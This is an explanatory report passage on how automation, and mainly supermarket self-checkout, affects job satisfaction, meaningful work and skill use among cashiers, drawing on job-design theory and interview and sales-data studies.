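# Self-checkout, automation and job fulfilment: what the research shows for cashiers, factory workers and programmers

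## What job fulfilment means and how it is measured

Automation usually takes over some of a job's tasks, while the employee keeps the rest and picks up new ones. Supermarkets with self-checkout still need people to watch the machines, car plants with welding robots still have workers on the line, and software companies that use AI to write code still employ programmers. Economists have studied at length how such changes affect employment and wages. A smaller literature in psychology, economics and philosophy is about whether the people who stay still like the work, find it worth doing and use what they know.

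"Job fulfilment" is an everyday term that researchers seldom use in their measurements. They, instead, measure job satisfaction, meaningful work and the use of one's skills separately. The distinction matters because automation can increase one while reducing another.

### Satisfaction, meaning and skill

Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001), in *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, define job satisfaction as the degree to which an employee is satisfied and happy with the job. Surveys usually measure this overall feeling with one or a few statements. In the Job Diagnostic Survey, a 1970s questionnaire that became the standard one in job design research, respondents rate their agreement with "Generally speaking, I am very satisfied with this job" on a seven-point scale. Their answer can reflect anything about the job, including the pay, the hours and the manager.

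Meaningful work is a narrower concept than job satisfaction. Martela and Riekki (2018), in *Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence*, define it as the experience of one's work as significant and valuable in itself. One of their survey items is "I feel that my work has a meaning". They distinguish meaningful work from satisfaction because people can be satisfied with a job for many reasons, such as finding it pleasant, while meaning depends on whether the work fits what they value.

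The Job Diagnostic Survey measures skill use with the statement "The job requires me to use a number of complex or high-level skills". This describes the job, whereas Martela and Riekki measure how competent workers feel with the statement "At work, I feel capable at what I do". An experienced cashier moved to a task that takes ten minutes to learn may feel capable while using almost none of her skills.

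The same worker can score differently on meaning, skill use and satisfaction. A care assistant may find the work deeply worthwhile but be unhappy with the job because of the shifts and the pay. An analyst may use advanced statistics every day on reports that nobody reads, which is skilled work with little meaning, and still be quite content if the salary is good and the colleagues are pleasant. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, give the example of factory workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes, who are much more likely to find their work meaningful than workers who fill small boxes with paper clips, even where the two jobs take about the same skill.

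The measures tend to move together. Among the 658 employees in Hackman and Oldham's study, the typical correlation between finding the work meaningful and being satisfied with the job was 0.64, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, about 41 percent in this case. For skill variety and satisfaction, the correlation was only 0.32, or about 10 percent shared variation. Steady satisfaction scores after a machine arrives are therefore weak evidence that the work still uses the same variety of skills, and only partial evidence that workers still find it as meaningful.

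People also seem to value meaning separately from money. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) cites a study by Hu and Hirsch in which people would accept an average salary of $32,666 for a meaningful job but wanted $52,498 for a meaningless one.

### What makes work fulfilling

Much of the research on automation and job quality draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. In *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017) centre the theory on three basic psychological needs that they say all employees have: competence, autonomy and relatedness. Competence means feeling effective at what one does, autonomy means feeling that one acts by choice, and relatedness means feeling connected to others through mutual care.

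According to the theory, people are more likely to work willingly when their work meets these needs. The clearest case is intrinsic motivation, which Gagné, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and shaping the future of work with self-determination theory*, define as doing something for its own sake, out of interest and enjoyment. Extrinsic motivation, by contrast, is doing something as a means to an end, such as pay. Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, survey workplace research on the decades-old theory and propose ways to extend it.

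Martela and Riekki tested whether the three needs, autonomy, competence and relatedness, are linked to meaningful work. They surveyed 594 employees in Finland, 342 people in India and 373 in the United States. In the Finnish group, each need was linked to meaningful work after controlling for the other two, and autonomy had the strongest link. Together with age, position and sample group, the three needs accounted for half of the variation in how meaningful people found their work.

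The authors then added a fourth factor, beneficence, which is the sense that one's work benefits other people. This raised the explained share of the variation in meaning to 61 percent, and beneficence became by far the strongest predictor. Each factor was linked to meaning in all three countries, except for competence in the United States.

These are correlations from single surveys. The Finnish sample leaned heavily towards specialists and managers, and about a tenth were manufacturing workers. The beneficence result calls for some caution because one of the three items measuring meaning, "Our work community does something valuable", is already close to beneficence. Still, the result suggests that measuring the three needs alone could miss a loss. When a machine takes over serving customers, a worker may keep her autonomy and skill but lose the sense of having helped someone.

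Researchers use the term "autonomy" in two ways. Martela and Riekki's item, "I feel my choices on my job express who I really am", concerns the whole self. Nikolova and colleagues, who study industrial robots, ask whether workers can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. A nurse who follows strict protocols may score high on the first measure and low on the second. Machines affect the second kind of autonomy most directly, because they can set the order and pace of work without changing workers' sense of who they are.

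Philosophers have drawn up a somewhat longer list. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, identify five aspects of meaningful work:

- having a purpose to work towards
- good relationships with the people at work
- using one's skills and developing them further
- respect, both from oneself and from others
- autonomy

Relationships, skills and autonomy correspond closely to relatedness, competence and autonomy in self-determination theory. Purpose is close to beneficence, though a purpose can also be, for example, keeping up a craft. Recognition, or respect from others, is the main addition. It depends on what colleagues, managers and customers think of the work, and introducing a machine can change their opinion even if the worker's tasks stay the same.

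For each aspect, Smids and colleagues describe ways a robot could make work more or less meaningful. Their analysis is conceptual, so it identifies effects to look for but not how often they occur.

### A formula for a motivating job

Hackman and Oldham approached the matter from the side of the job. Their job characteristics model starts from five features that an employer can change:

- Skill variety is the range of different activities and skills that the job calls for.
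- Task identity is the extent to which the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work from beginning to end.
- Task significance is the job's effect on the lives or work of other people.
- Autonomy is freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it.
- Feedback is clear information, coming from the work itself, about how well one is doing.

In the model, these features act through three states of mind. Variety, identity and significance make the work feel meaningful, autonomy makes workers feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. Workers feel good when they learn that they have personally done well at something they care about, and that feeling keeps them trying. They don't get that feeling if they never find out how the work turned out or had no say in it.

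This reasoning explains the shape of the formula:

**Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback**

Researchers score each feature from 1 to 7. The formula averages the three features behind meaning, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. It then multiplies that average by the scores for autonomy and feedback, giving a result from 1 to 343. A very low score on either autonomy or feedback therefore lowers the total sharply, even if the rest of the job scores well.

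Some invented scores show what this implies for automation. A job scores 3 for variety, 5 for identity and 4 for significance, which average 4. With autonomy at 3 and feedback at 5, its motivating potential is 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. A machine then takes over the most repetitive task, leaving the worker with a more varied mix of duties, so variety rises to 6 and the average to 5. The motivating potential falls to 50 if the machine sets the pace and autonomy drops to 2, but rises to 100 if the worker controls the machine and autonomy increases to 4.

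| Invented job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Formula | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Machine sets the pace | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 22 |
| Worker controls the machine | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 100 | 24 |

The last column adds the five scores instead of multiplying, which reverses the result in the middle row. The worker whose machine sets the pace has a worse job than before under the formula but a slightly better one under simple addition, so it matters whether multiplying is right.

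The evidence mostly favours adding. Hackman and Oldham compared the two methods using their data from 62 different jobs in seven organisations. The formula correlated 0.49 with general job satisfaction and the simple sum 0.52, and the sum also correlated more strongly with their other two measures. They judged the differences too small to matter in practice, but conceded that the formula had shown no advantage. One likely reason is that multiplication compounds measurement errors. A careless answer about autonomy that shifts the sum by a point or two can double the product.

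In *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (1987), Fried and Ferris reviewed nearly 200 studies and pooled the results of many of them (76, according to Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet). Boonzaier and colleagues report that Fried and Ferris found the simple sum predicts work outcomes better than the formula does. They also describe a study of 1,193 male blue-collar workers in Ontario in which the sum again did best. The only result they report in the formula's favour comes from a study of 94 nursing employees, in which the formula was better at detecting differences in how people react to the same job. Boonzaier and colleagues recommend using the sum.

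The evidence for the rest of the model is uneven. The five features are correlated with how people feel about their jobs. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, combined 259 studies with 219,625 participants and found that motivational features of this kind explained 34 percent of the variation in job satisfaction. The links with performance and absence are weaker. Hackman and Oldham suggested that part of this difference may come from the method, since workers described their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, and a person in a good mood may rate both generously. Behson and colleagues found only thirteen studies that had tested the model's full chain from features through states of mind to outcomes.

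The safest reading of the invented example is that losing autonomy counts against a job, and that gains elsewhere can make up for it, at least on average. Most of this research compares people in different jobs at one point in time, but someone who has just lost control over her pace may take it harder than someone who never had it. Hackman and Oldham also found that the model's links were stronger among employees who wanted personal growth from their work, although even those who wanted it least tended to prefer the richer jobs. Boonzaier and colleagues doubt that later studies support this difference in the strength of the links.

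### Two predictions about machines

Routine tasks follow rules explicit enough for a machine to carry out, and they are often dull, dirty or dangerous. People who expect automation to improve work argue that handing these tasks to machines gives employees more time for the parts of the job that call for judgement, creativity or dealing with people. Nikolova and colleagues trace the hope that machines will relieve people of drudgery back to Karl Marx.

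Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith who was also a Marxist, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers in capitalist firms separate the planning of work from the doing of it. They collect skilled workers' knowledge, move it into offices and procedures, and hand back simplified tasks that lower-paid and more easily replaced people can do. Machinery takes this further because it fixes the method and pace in advance.

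Later writers call the result deskilling. The word covers three changes that can occur separately: the job may require less skill, the worker may have fewer chances to use her skills, or her skills may fade from lack of practice.

Braverman thought the same machines could instead give workers more command over production, and that the choice lay with whoever controlled the machines. He wrote about the content of jobs and deliberately left out how workers felt about them. Surveys of job satisfaction therefore neither prove nor refute his thesis, even when deskilled workers report being satisfied.

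The disagreement is about how workers spend the time a machine frees, and who decides. In a case study by Barrett and co-authors (2012), summarised by Nikolova and colleagues, a drug-dispensing robot improved some jobs at a hospital pharmacy and worsened others. The pharmacists got medicines faster and spent more time counselling patients, which they found more interesting. Their assistants, who had previously selected the medicines and delivered them to the pharmacists, now loaded packets into the robot. It directed where each item went, so the assistants' knowledge of the shelves was no longer useful.

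The technicians gained, though they had started out doing much the same work as the assistants. The robot often stalled, and only technicians were allowed to repair it, even when an assistant knew how. The hospital had made that rule for reasons unrelated to the technology. An average over the whole pharmacy might have shown no change.

### Why the effect of a machine is hard to measure

Even with good survey items, a researcher has to work out what the scores would have been without the machine. Survivor bias makes this harder when a survey reaches only those who stayed in the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store has 100 cashiers. Eighty rate their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7 and twenty rate it at 3, for an average of 5.0. New machines lower everyone's satisfaction by 0.3, the twenty unhappiest quit, and the store does not replace them. The next survey shows an average of 5.2,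 so satisfaction appears to have risen even though it fell for every cashier.

The bias can also make a job look less fulfilling than it is, if the happiest employees win promotion or find better jobs elsewhere. Researchers can correct for this by following the same individuals over time and questioning those who leave, but this is expensive and few studies do it.

Many studies instead use cross-sectional surveys, which compare people who work with the technology to those who do not at a single point in time. The two groups may have differed from the start. Nikolova and colleagues describe research by Gorny and Woodard (2020), who found lower job satisfaction in occupations that are easier to automate. They attributed this more to monotony and a lack of perceived meaning in those jobs than to fear of replacement, so the jobs that get automated may already have been dull.

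Workers also choose their jobs, and someone who cares a lot about autonomy may avoid a highly automated industry. Repeating the survey helps only partly if each round reaches new people. Nikolova and colleagues use a European survey of different workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021, so the data can show how an industry changed but not how any one person's experience did.

The other difficulty is that employers usually make other changes when they introduce technology. A supermarket may install self-checkout and cut staff hours in the same month, and a company may introduce software that both helps employees and records what they do. If satisfaction then drops, any of these changes could be the cause. Statisticians call it confounding when two possible causes change together and researchers cannot separate their effects in the data.

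Comparing stores that installed self-checkout and cut staff hours with otherwise similar stores that installed it and kept their staff would help separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the cuts. Researchers would still have to decide whether the cuts count as part of the machines' effect. If a chain buys the machines in order to cut hours, the cuts are part of how automation changed the job. A study that adjusts for staffing would then estimate the effect of installing the machines without cutting hours, which the chain would not have done.

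## How self-checkout changes a cashier's tasks

Grocers were handing work to customers long before they bought self-checkout machines. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a shopper usually gave a clerk a list, and the clerk measured out and packed each item. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly shop, where customers took packaged goods off the shelves themselves. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) recount in *Pseudo-Automation* that self-service became the normal way to shop in the United States as packaging, barcodes and scanners improved. The employee at the front of the shop still added up the bill, took the money and packed the bags.

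After barcode scanners arrived in the 1970s, cashiers no longer had to memorise prices. Mateescu and Elish (2019) note in *AI in Context* that a scanner was not necessarily faster than an experienced cashier with a good memory. But it gave managers a running count of each cashier's scans per hour. Making cashiers' knowledge of prices unnecessary while monitoring their speed is close to what Braverman meant by separating knowledge from the worker.

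When US retailers began to pilot self-checkout in the 1990s, the cashier's job would probably have scored unevenly on Hackman and Oldham's five features. Variety and autonomy were low. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*, an official profile of the occupation, describes the work as often repetitive and requiring a few weeks of training at most. But a cashier handled each purchase from the first item to the receipt, and could tell at once whether the customer was happy.

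Cashiers mostly valued the contact with customers. The grocery workers Mateescu and Elish interviewed in Los Angeles often named the "human touch" as an important part of the work, and often as their reason for choosing the front of the store over a job behind the scenes. One said that you don't check out someone who has been coming for years "as if they're just an object". But managers wanted cashiers to be both friendly and quick, and many cashiers had no time to talk. Clerks in busy shops with long queues also tend to show less warmth than clerks in slow ones. Self-checkout therefore had little craft left to take away, but it could take away some human contact, which the pace of the line already limited.

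### Adoption and the outlook for jobs

The share of US supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6 percent in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003. Moradi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 96 percent of US grocery stores now offer it and that 29 percent of grocery transactions go through it. That would mean most transactions still go through a cashier. *Disappearing Jobs* (2026), a bulletin from the insurance trade association PIA Western Alliance, gives a rougher figure of about 38 percent of grocery lanes in 2025. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have cut back on self-checkout, often citing theft and other losses.

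The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,106,300 cashiers in 2025 and projects 2,905,700 in 2035, a fall of 200,600, or about 6 percent. It attributes the decline to online shopping and to technology such as self-service checkouts. *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which the Bureau updated in August 2026, lists cashiers first, ahead of general office clerks, with a projected loss of 156,200 jobs.

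Even so, the same projection includes about 521,300 openings for cashiers each year, or roughly one for every six jobs. All of them are to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Millions of people will still work as cashiers, many of them new to the job, and the official description of their duties now includes overseeing self-checkout stands.

### Moving work to the customer

Self-checkout, which retailers and industry analysts often describe as automation, moves a task from a paid worker to an unpaid customer. Moradi and colleagues call it pseudo-automation because the customer still has to find the barcode, scan the item and bag it.

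A store might want this anyway because it pays for less of the work. In an invented example, a cashier scans and packs a basket in two minutes. At self-checkout, the customer takes four minutes and an attendant spends another half minute clearing an error. The total work rises from two minutes to four and a half, but the store pays for only half a minute, so its wage bill per basket falls by three-quarters.

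The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use self-checkout as an example of a "so-so technology", one that reduces the demand for workers without much benefit to productivity or consumers. Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* quotes an MIT task force, which reasoned that self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, or firms would have stuck with cashiers. But the task force thought it displaces many workers for that gain, compared with an innovation such as electric lighting, which helped people do their jobs better.

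Pseudo-automation is easy to confuse with so-so technology, but the first term refers to who does the task and the second to how much anyone gains. A machine that scanned and packed everything by itself, but no faster or more cheaply than a cashier, would be real automation but still a so-so technology.

Self-checkout shifts scanning from cashiers to customers. Customers have no training, nobody pays them to be accurate, and the store can't discipline them as it can employees. Some get stuck, some make mistakes and some steal, so the cashier's new work is to help, correct and watch them. Checkouts at the clothing chain Uniqlo come closer to true automation because they read radio tags on the clothes, so nobody has to scan anything.

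Customers may not notice how much a self-checkout attendant does. *AI in Context* describes how one co-author put a bunch of bananas on a self-checkout scanner and was impressed when the machine identified them. She praised the machine to the attendant, who laughed. The attendant had seen the bananas from her own workstation and typed in the code. Smids and colleagues count recognition among the aspects of meaningful work, and it is hard for attendants to get when customers credit the machine with the attendants' work.

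### Three changes to the work

The most detailed account of these jobs comes from Moradi and colleagues, who interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states by video call, for 26 to 55 minutes each. All of them had worked with self-checkout for at least a year and had also worked at a staffed till in the same store. The stores included grocery stores, dollar stores, convenience stores and big-box retailers.

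The researchers recruited the first ten people in January 2023 through a workers' rights organisation and a Reddit forum called r/retailhell. Since members of these groups may be unhappier with their employers than most, the researchers recruited the other twelve with a Facebook advertisement aimed at cashiers. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two rounds. Survivor bias is a more serious weakness, because only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers. The sample therefore almost entirely misses people who quit from stress, lost their jobs or were promoted. With only 22 people, the interviews can show what kinds of change occur but not how common each one is.

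A self-checkout attendant may deal with four, six or more customers at once, while a cashier at a staffed till deals with one. One big-box worker described running back and forth between registers to check IDs and take off discounts while managers wanted customers to move through quickly. He said a second employee would have relieved the pressure. Watching several machines also makes theft harder to prevent. A grocery cashier said some thieves deliberately set off an alert at one machine to draw the attendant away from another.

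Self-checkout duty can also be dull. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania, whose older customers avoided the machines, found it boring most of the time and stressful whenever the machines got busy. He tidied nearby displays during quiet periods. Another attendant played games on his phone when the manager wasn't around.

Ordinary cashiers follow a procedure, and even their precautions against theft are drilled routines. One store manager recited the reminders "BOB" (look at the bottom of the basket) and "LISA" (look inside for all items). A self-checkout attendant usually meets a customer because something has gone wrong. For example, the weight sensor may have stopped the sale because the customer shifted a bag, or the customer may want to remove an item or buy alcohol, which the machine doesn't allow without an employee.

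Self-checkout moves the routine part of the job to the customer and leaves the attendant with the exceptions. Optimists about automation predict this kind of division, but they probably expect the remaining work to involve more judgement than clearing a false alarm from a weight sensor.

Customers with a few simple items tend to use the machines, while those with a full trolley or a complicated purchase go to a cashier. Several of the people interviewed said this had made staffed tills more tiring, and one said, "I feel like it's more pressure working as the cashier." They lifted, scanned and bagged large orders, sometimes with nobody to help pack, while the next customer grew impatient. Some stores also timed them.

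### Checking the claim about harder baskets

Cashiers may remember a very large order better than they notice a drop in small ones, so their memories are a poor guide to how their work changes. *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sales records from 20 stores of a South Korean office-supplies chain, covering January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the stores installed self-checkout during that time. The researchers compared the change in those three with the change in the other 17 over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out fixed differences between stores and any trend that affects them all.

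| Change after self-checkout, at staffed tills | All hours | Peak hours | Off-peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | −15.9% | −16.0% | −8.4% |
| Value of an average purchase | +7.4% | +6.6% | no clear change |
| Number of cashiers | −4.1% | −2.9% | −5.7% |
| Purchases per cashier | −9.9% | −11.5% | no clear change |

Purchases at the staffed tills became fewer and larger, as the American cashiers described, and each cashier handled about a tenth fewer of them. Together, these changes reduced the money each cashier took by about 3 percent overall and by nearly 6 percent at peak hours. A typical purchase may have become more work while the cashier's total load became a little lighter. Business customers, however, kept using the staffed tills as much as before, and each cashier handled about 5 percent more of their purchases.

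This is only a partial test. Kim and colleagues measured purchases in money, which doesn't show how many items cashiers scanned. Thirty cheap notebooks take thirty times as many scans as one expensive printer. The stores were also quiet, with an average of about 82 purchases per cashier per day, so cashiers may already have been under little strain. Only three stores adopted the machines, so a local change at one of them could account for much of the result. When the researchers compared the adopting stores with a smaller set of closely matched ones, they still found a drop in purchases per cashier but no longer found one in the number of cashiers.

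Fewer purchases per cashier could also mean either that cashiers had more time to spare or that each purchase took longer. The researchers mention a period of adjustment and more complex tasks as possible reasons. They did not interview or survey any employees, so their data do not support their remark that self-service has been "liberating" for staff.

The American and Korean evidence may both be right, because a cashier's workload depends on how many staffed tills the store keeps open. Suppose five cashiers serve 100 customers an hour, or 20 each, and the 40 customers with the smallest baskets move to the machines. The remaining 60 have larger baskets, and each cashier would serve 15 of them if the store kept four staffed tills, or 30 if it kept two. One interviewed worker, who monitored self-checkout at a big-box store in Georgia, said the machines drew more customers than the tills because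 the store had "way less cashiers". In the Korean stores, the number of cashiers hardly fell.

### Helping customers while policing them

The attendant's new tasks also affect how she gets on with customers. One grocery cashier told Moradi and colleagues that a customer had asked for help that day after ringing up organic lemons by mistake. When the cashier came over, she saw two unscanned items in the customer's bag and asked whether the customer wanted to pay for them, and the customer swore at her. Later the cashier pointed out some meat at the bottom of two women's cart, and they demanded to know why she was watching them.

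Moradi and colleagues call the self-checkout attendant's role adversarial. She has to enforce the store's rules against the same customers she is supposed to please. Even honest customers are often annoyed by the time the attendant arrives, because the machine has just stopped working. The researchers' interviews can't show how often this turns into abuse, but The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* surveyed retail workers and found more customer incivility at stores with self-checkout.

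Most of the interviewed workers had little training in preventing theft. Stores tended to tell them not to intervene, partly because a thief might be armed, but still relied on them to notice theft. Some disliked watching customers even when nothing happened. A dollar-store attendant called it "stalky" and said it made him cringe. Another worker did not like being the type of person who expects customers to steal, and later moved to the deli counter.

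Cashiers had two main ways of avoiding conflict with customers. The first, which the researchers call scapegoating, is to blame the machine. When an alert suggests theft, the attendant says something like "you know how computers are" and resolves it. At one health-food store, employees ran after customers who had left without paying and told them that their card hadn't gone through, so they could come back and pay without admitting anything. Blaming the machine can even put customer and attendant on the same side, since customers tend to agree that the computers are stupid.

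The other technique, hyperservicing, is watching people by being extremely helpful. A home-improvement worker said that he and his colleagues would ask customers they suspected what they were building, whether they had found everything and how the staff could help. This had led people to abandon several carts of expensive goods near the exit, where the staff recovered them. The Pennsylvania cashier called the technique "aggressive hospitality" and used it all over the store.

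Hyperservicing requires more judgement than scapegoating. The machine usually prompts the scapegoating, and the attendant only has to smooth things over. With hyperservicing, she has to decide for herself whether someone is stealing and whether to step in. Both take tact, so the attendant's job isn't simply deskilled, but this skill doesn't necessarily make the work more meaningful. Showing a confused customer how to pay may well give the attendant what Martela and Riekki call beneficence, while pretending to help someone in order to watch him probably doesn't.

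More accurate machines would raise fewer false alarms, which would mean fewer tense encounters. But they could also make the remaining encounters harder. Moradi and colleagues point out that attendants can blame the machine only because everyone knows it makes mistakes. If customers came to believe that the alerts were always right, an attendant who answered one would in effect be accusing someone of theft.

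### Cashiers who prefer self-checkout duty

A good number of the same workers liked self-checkout, or at least preferred it to the till, for different reasons. A former cashier at a home-improvement store found it more interesting. Rushes were stressful, but after each one she could wipe down the machines, check the receipt paper and catch her breath. "I felt like I wasn't just standing around doing nothing as much," she said. The work gave her variety, and she seems to have had some choice over what to do next during quiet spells.

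Other workers liked self-checkout because it was physically easier. The worker in Georgia contrasted ringing up and bagging a huge order with standing by while customers bagged their own. Moradi and colleagues report that the lighter load made self-checkout the preferable post in many cases. It also gave workers some relief from monitoring. At the till, managers timed cashiers and the whole queue watched them, whereas at self-checkout customers set much of the pace.

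Three of the 22 preferred self-checkout duty because it was relatively easy to stand by and step in only when something went wrong. One of them was the Pennsylvania cashier, who preferred it even though he found it boring most of the time. His preference might appear in a satisfaction survey as an improvement in the job, even though he used few of his skills for most of the shift.

Other workers found attending self-checkout boring. A manager at the health-food store, who mostly did cashiering himself, said that most of his colleagues preferred a normal register because there was always something to do. The home-improvement cashier had said nearly the opposite. The difference may come partly from how busy the store is, since an attendant has much less to do without customers, and partly from temperament. Rotating people between the two posts would give both kinds of worker some of what they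 like, but nobody in these studies tested that.

In some stores, the machines gave cashiers time for other work. A woman at a gas-station convenience store said self-checkout freed her to make drinks and stock shelves, which were already part of her job. She wasn't worried about losing the job, because the store was busy enough to still need people.

Self-checkout duty can also carry some status. Mateescu and Elish found that stores gave it to more experienced employees, the reverse of what they had expected. "Usually, we want our most experienced cashiers on these robots," one sales manager told them, because an inattentive attendant would let unpaid goods through. Mateescu and Elish compare the work to directing traffic at a complicated intersection. At a large Los Angeles supermarket, a cashier they call Lisa had to read customers' body language, since people who got stuck often froze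 instead of asking for help. She could manage four machines but hated the side with six.

Luis, a colleague in his fifties, had once repaired equipment for a living. The staff knew he was good with machines and often asked him to unjam the cash dispensers. Repairs were not in his job description, however, and Mateescu and Elish found that stores usually neither acknowledged nor paid for the new skills that the machines required. Luis was therefore using more of his abilities than he would have at a till, for the same wage. In the hospital pharmacy, by contrast, the rules kept assistants from making repairs they knew how to do.

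Managers in an earlier study also described cashiers losing some skills and gaining others. For *The End of the (Checkout) Line*, Andrews interviewed 15 store managers at seven supermarkets of one chain in the northeastern United States, along with the president of the local union. He concluded that self-checkout reduced the need for routine tasks such as scanning but added tasks such as supervising. He did not ask cashiers how they felt about these changes.

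### Staffing and who decides

Managers and cashiers disagree most about hours. The managers Andrews interviewed said they scheduled as many hours as before, or more, and could not hire fast enough. "I would literally hire twenty cashiers tomorrow if I could," one told him. Andrews also found no lasting decline in supermarket employment in figures up to 2010. A store manager in Los Angeles told Mateescu and Elish that self-checkout freed cashiers to help elsewhere in the store.

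Cashiers in the same Los Angeles stores saw self-checkout as a way to cut hours. One said that managers deliberately let the lines at the staffed tills grow until frustrated customers gave up and used the machines. Higher management set quotas for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and workers complained that the quotas kept rising. One store was struggling to reach its target of 30 percent. Its employees had to persuade elderly customers, whom they might have enjoyed serving, to use the machines, but many refused or needed so much help that they slowed the line.

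*Worker Voices* (Kinder and Lenhart, 2019), based on interviews by the think tank New America, mainly presents the cashiers' side. Retail workers across the United States particularly disliked self-checkout. They blamed it for lost hours, and some were already struggling to get enough shifts to pay their bills or qualify for health insurance. In Axios' *What the future of work looks like today* (2019), a fast-food worker described a restaurant that had gone from three cashiers to one cashier and some computers. Some workers also felt that their employer saw them merely as a cost.

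Cuts to checkout hours can go unnoticed, and expected cuts do not always happen. The health-food manager in Moradi and colleagues' study said that head office had slashed his store's checkout budget, but nobody felt it because the store had never been able to hire enough people to spend it all. A manager at a convenience store on a military base asked to replace a retired colleague and got a self-checkout machine instead, which his boss jokingly called his third employee. No one lost a job, but the remaining staff never got the help they had asked for. A count of layoffs would not include the unfilled job, although it affects how hard they work.

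*Workers in Transition* (Andrejevic and Podkalicka, 2025) reports similar complaints from Australia. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Monash University interviewed 30 people who worked in shops, supermarkets and warehouses. They found that face-to-face contact at self-checkout consisted largely of solving problems and preventing theft. Experienced workers worried that the social side of the job was disappearing. Sixteen of the interviewees belonged to or had ties with the retail workers' union, which also supported the research, so the group may have been more critical than most.

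One Australian attendant's fitness tracker recorded five kilometres of walking in an eight-hour shift, all within an area of 19 by 30 floor tiles. Her store added no staff at Christmas or Easter. Some American cashiers found self-checkout physically easier, but how tiring the work is evidently depends on how many machines one person covers. Some of the Australians compared the surveillance to Big Brother, while others welcomed cameras because they made the workplace safer or could show what had happened in an incident.

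Very few of the workers in any of these studies had a say in how the machines were set up. Cordelia Cooper, a cashier with 41 years of experience, spoke at the launch of the New America report about her grocery chain's new self-checkout system. Brookings quotes her as saying that it "wasn't ergonomically right. It hurt the body." Nobody from the company had asked the cashiers how it was working. The people who made the decision were not the ones who knew that a higher counter, a second attendant at busy times or four machines instead of six would have made the job noticeably better without changing the technology.

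## Cashiers who measure themselves against the machine

Self-checkout can change how cashiers judge their own work even when they are at an ordinary till, doing the same tasks as before. Moulaï, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *"All too human" or the emergence of a techno-induced feeling*, studied this at a European supermarket chain they call BigGrocery, where cashiers rotate from day to day between staffed tills and an adjacent self-checkout area. Kamila Moulaï, a management researcher who had worked as a student cashier for several years, interviewed thirteen of the cashiers in French for an average of 110 minutes each.

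The researchers were interested in the "ideal worker", the image of a perfect employee that people in a workplace measure themselves against. This image can motivate people if they could live up to it. The researchers argue that the machine became the ideal at BigGrocery, and no cashier can become a machine. They call the result a "techno-induced feeling of being less-able". They borrow this idea from research on ableism, which examines how organisations decide what counts as normal ability and who falls short.

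### How the machine became the standard

Before self-checkout, the cashiers compared themselves with one another, and there was more than one way to be good at the job. Théo recalled that ten years earlier "it was always possible to do better than a colleague". He added that the cashier who scanned fastest was rarely the customers' favourite.

Once the machines arrived, cashiers felt that customers held them to a different standard. "Even if it is automatic, we are compared with the self-checkout," said Sabrina. The cashiers associated the machines with constant concentration and no cash errors. Eight of the thirteen said explicitly that the machine had these qualities, which made it the new ideal worker.

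Cashiers who measured themselves against the machine began to see friendliness as a distraction. Sabrina had once envied a colleague who knew customers' names and habits, and everyone had considered that colleague the perfect cashier. Sabrina said that today the same colleague "would almost be the weak link". Another cashier, Michel, reproached himself for asking customers about their children because it took time and broke his concentration.

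Some cashiers then felt worse at a job they had become better at. Clémence, who took much longer to scan items in the early 1990s, said that she was now faster and never made mistakes with the money, and yet "I feel like I am working poorly". If a survey had asked whether she felt capable at work, her answer might have wrongly suggested that she had lost skill, because the standard she judged herself by had changed.

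The cashiers also missed customers' appreciation. Simon used to feel proud when a demanding customer left with a smile, but customers who knew the machines now expected him to be quick and skip the greetings. Annick said people used to love her little jokes but no longer listened to them. Christian, whom customers had always liked, sometimes went home feeling what he called "a small void". In self-determination theory's terms, these cashiers had lost some of their relatedness as well as their sense of competence.

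Moulaï and her colleagues did not interview customers, so the cashiers may be partly wrong to believe that customers thought less of them. Someone who picks self-checkout because the queue is shorter isn't necessarily judging the cashier. Mathieu, however, took customers' silence as indifference, remarking that none of them had protested in the streets over the missing smiles. Whether or not the cashiers were right, they had less contact with customers.

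### Why the comparison is unfair

Simon described the self-checkout's error rate as "like zero", which is misleading because, by his own account, customers make scanning mistakes and call a cashier to fix them. He noticed that they were patient about their own mistakes but huffed and grumbled if he scanned an item twice and needed a couple of seconds to cancel it.

An invented example shows how this distorts the comparison. Customers at self-checkout make mistakes with ten baskets out of 100, and the attendant corrects all ten. A cashier at a staffed till makes a mistake with one basket out of 100. If everyone blames the customers for the ten mistakes, the cashier looks less accurate than the machine, although her till produced a tenth as many errors. She may also have been the attendant who corrected the other ten the day before. The researchers did not measure errors or speed at BigGrocery,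 so the real figures could be different.

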